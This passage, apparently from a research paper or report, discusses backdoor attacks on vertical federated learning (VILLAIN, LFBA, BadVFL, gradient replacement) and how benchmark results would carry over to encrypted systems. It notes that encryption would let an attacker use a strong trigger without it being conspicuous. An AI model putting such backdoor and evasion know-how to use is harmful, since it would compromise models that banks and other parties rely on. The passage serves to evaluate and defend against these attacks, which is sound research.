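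VILLAIN, LFBA and Xuan and colleagues' BadVFL rely on reading each sample's gradient, so their scores, including BadVFL's 99% on NUS-WIDE, are weak evidence of how well they would work on an encrypted system. The preference for the majority class and the instability between passes seem to come from how the models learn, so encryption would probably not change either.

The most reassuring result would no longer hold if the embeddings were encrypted, because the bank could not see their size. The attacker could then use a strong trigger without making it conspicuous.

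The benchmark offers only indirect evidence about gradient replacement. Several attacks that did well on artificially divided photographs did badly on other data, and the 2021 tests of gradient replacement mostly used digits and photographs split in half. But those tests also included NUS-WIDE, split into image and text features, which is close to a division that Zhao and colleagues consider realistic. Testing the attack on the other four datasets would be fairly simple, since researchers can add new attacks to BVBench and its simulated parties could exchange the same numbers with or without encryption.
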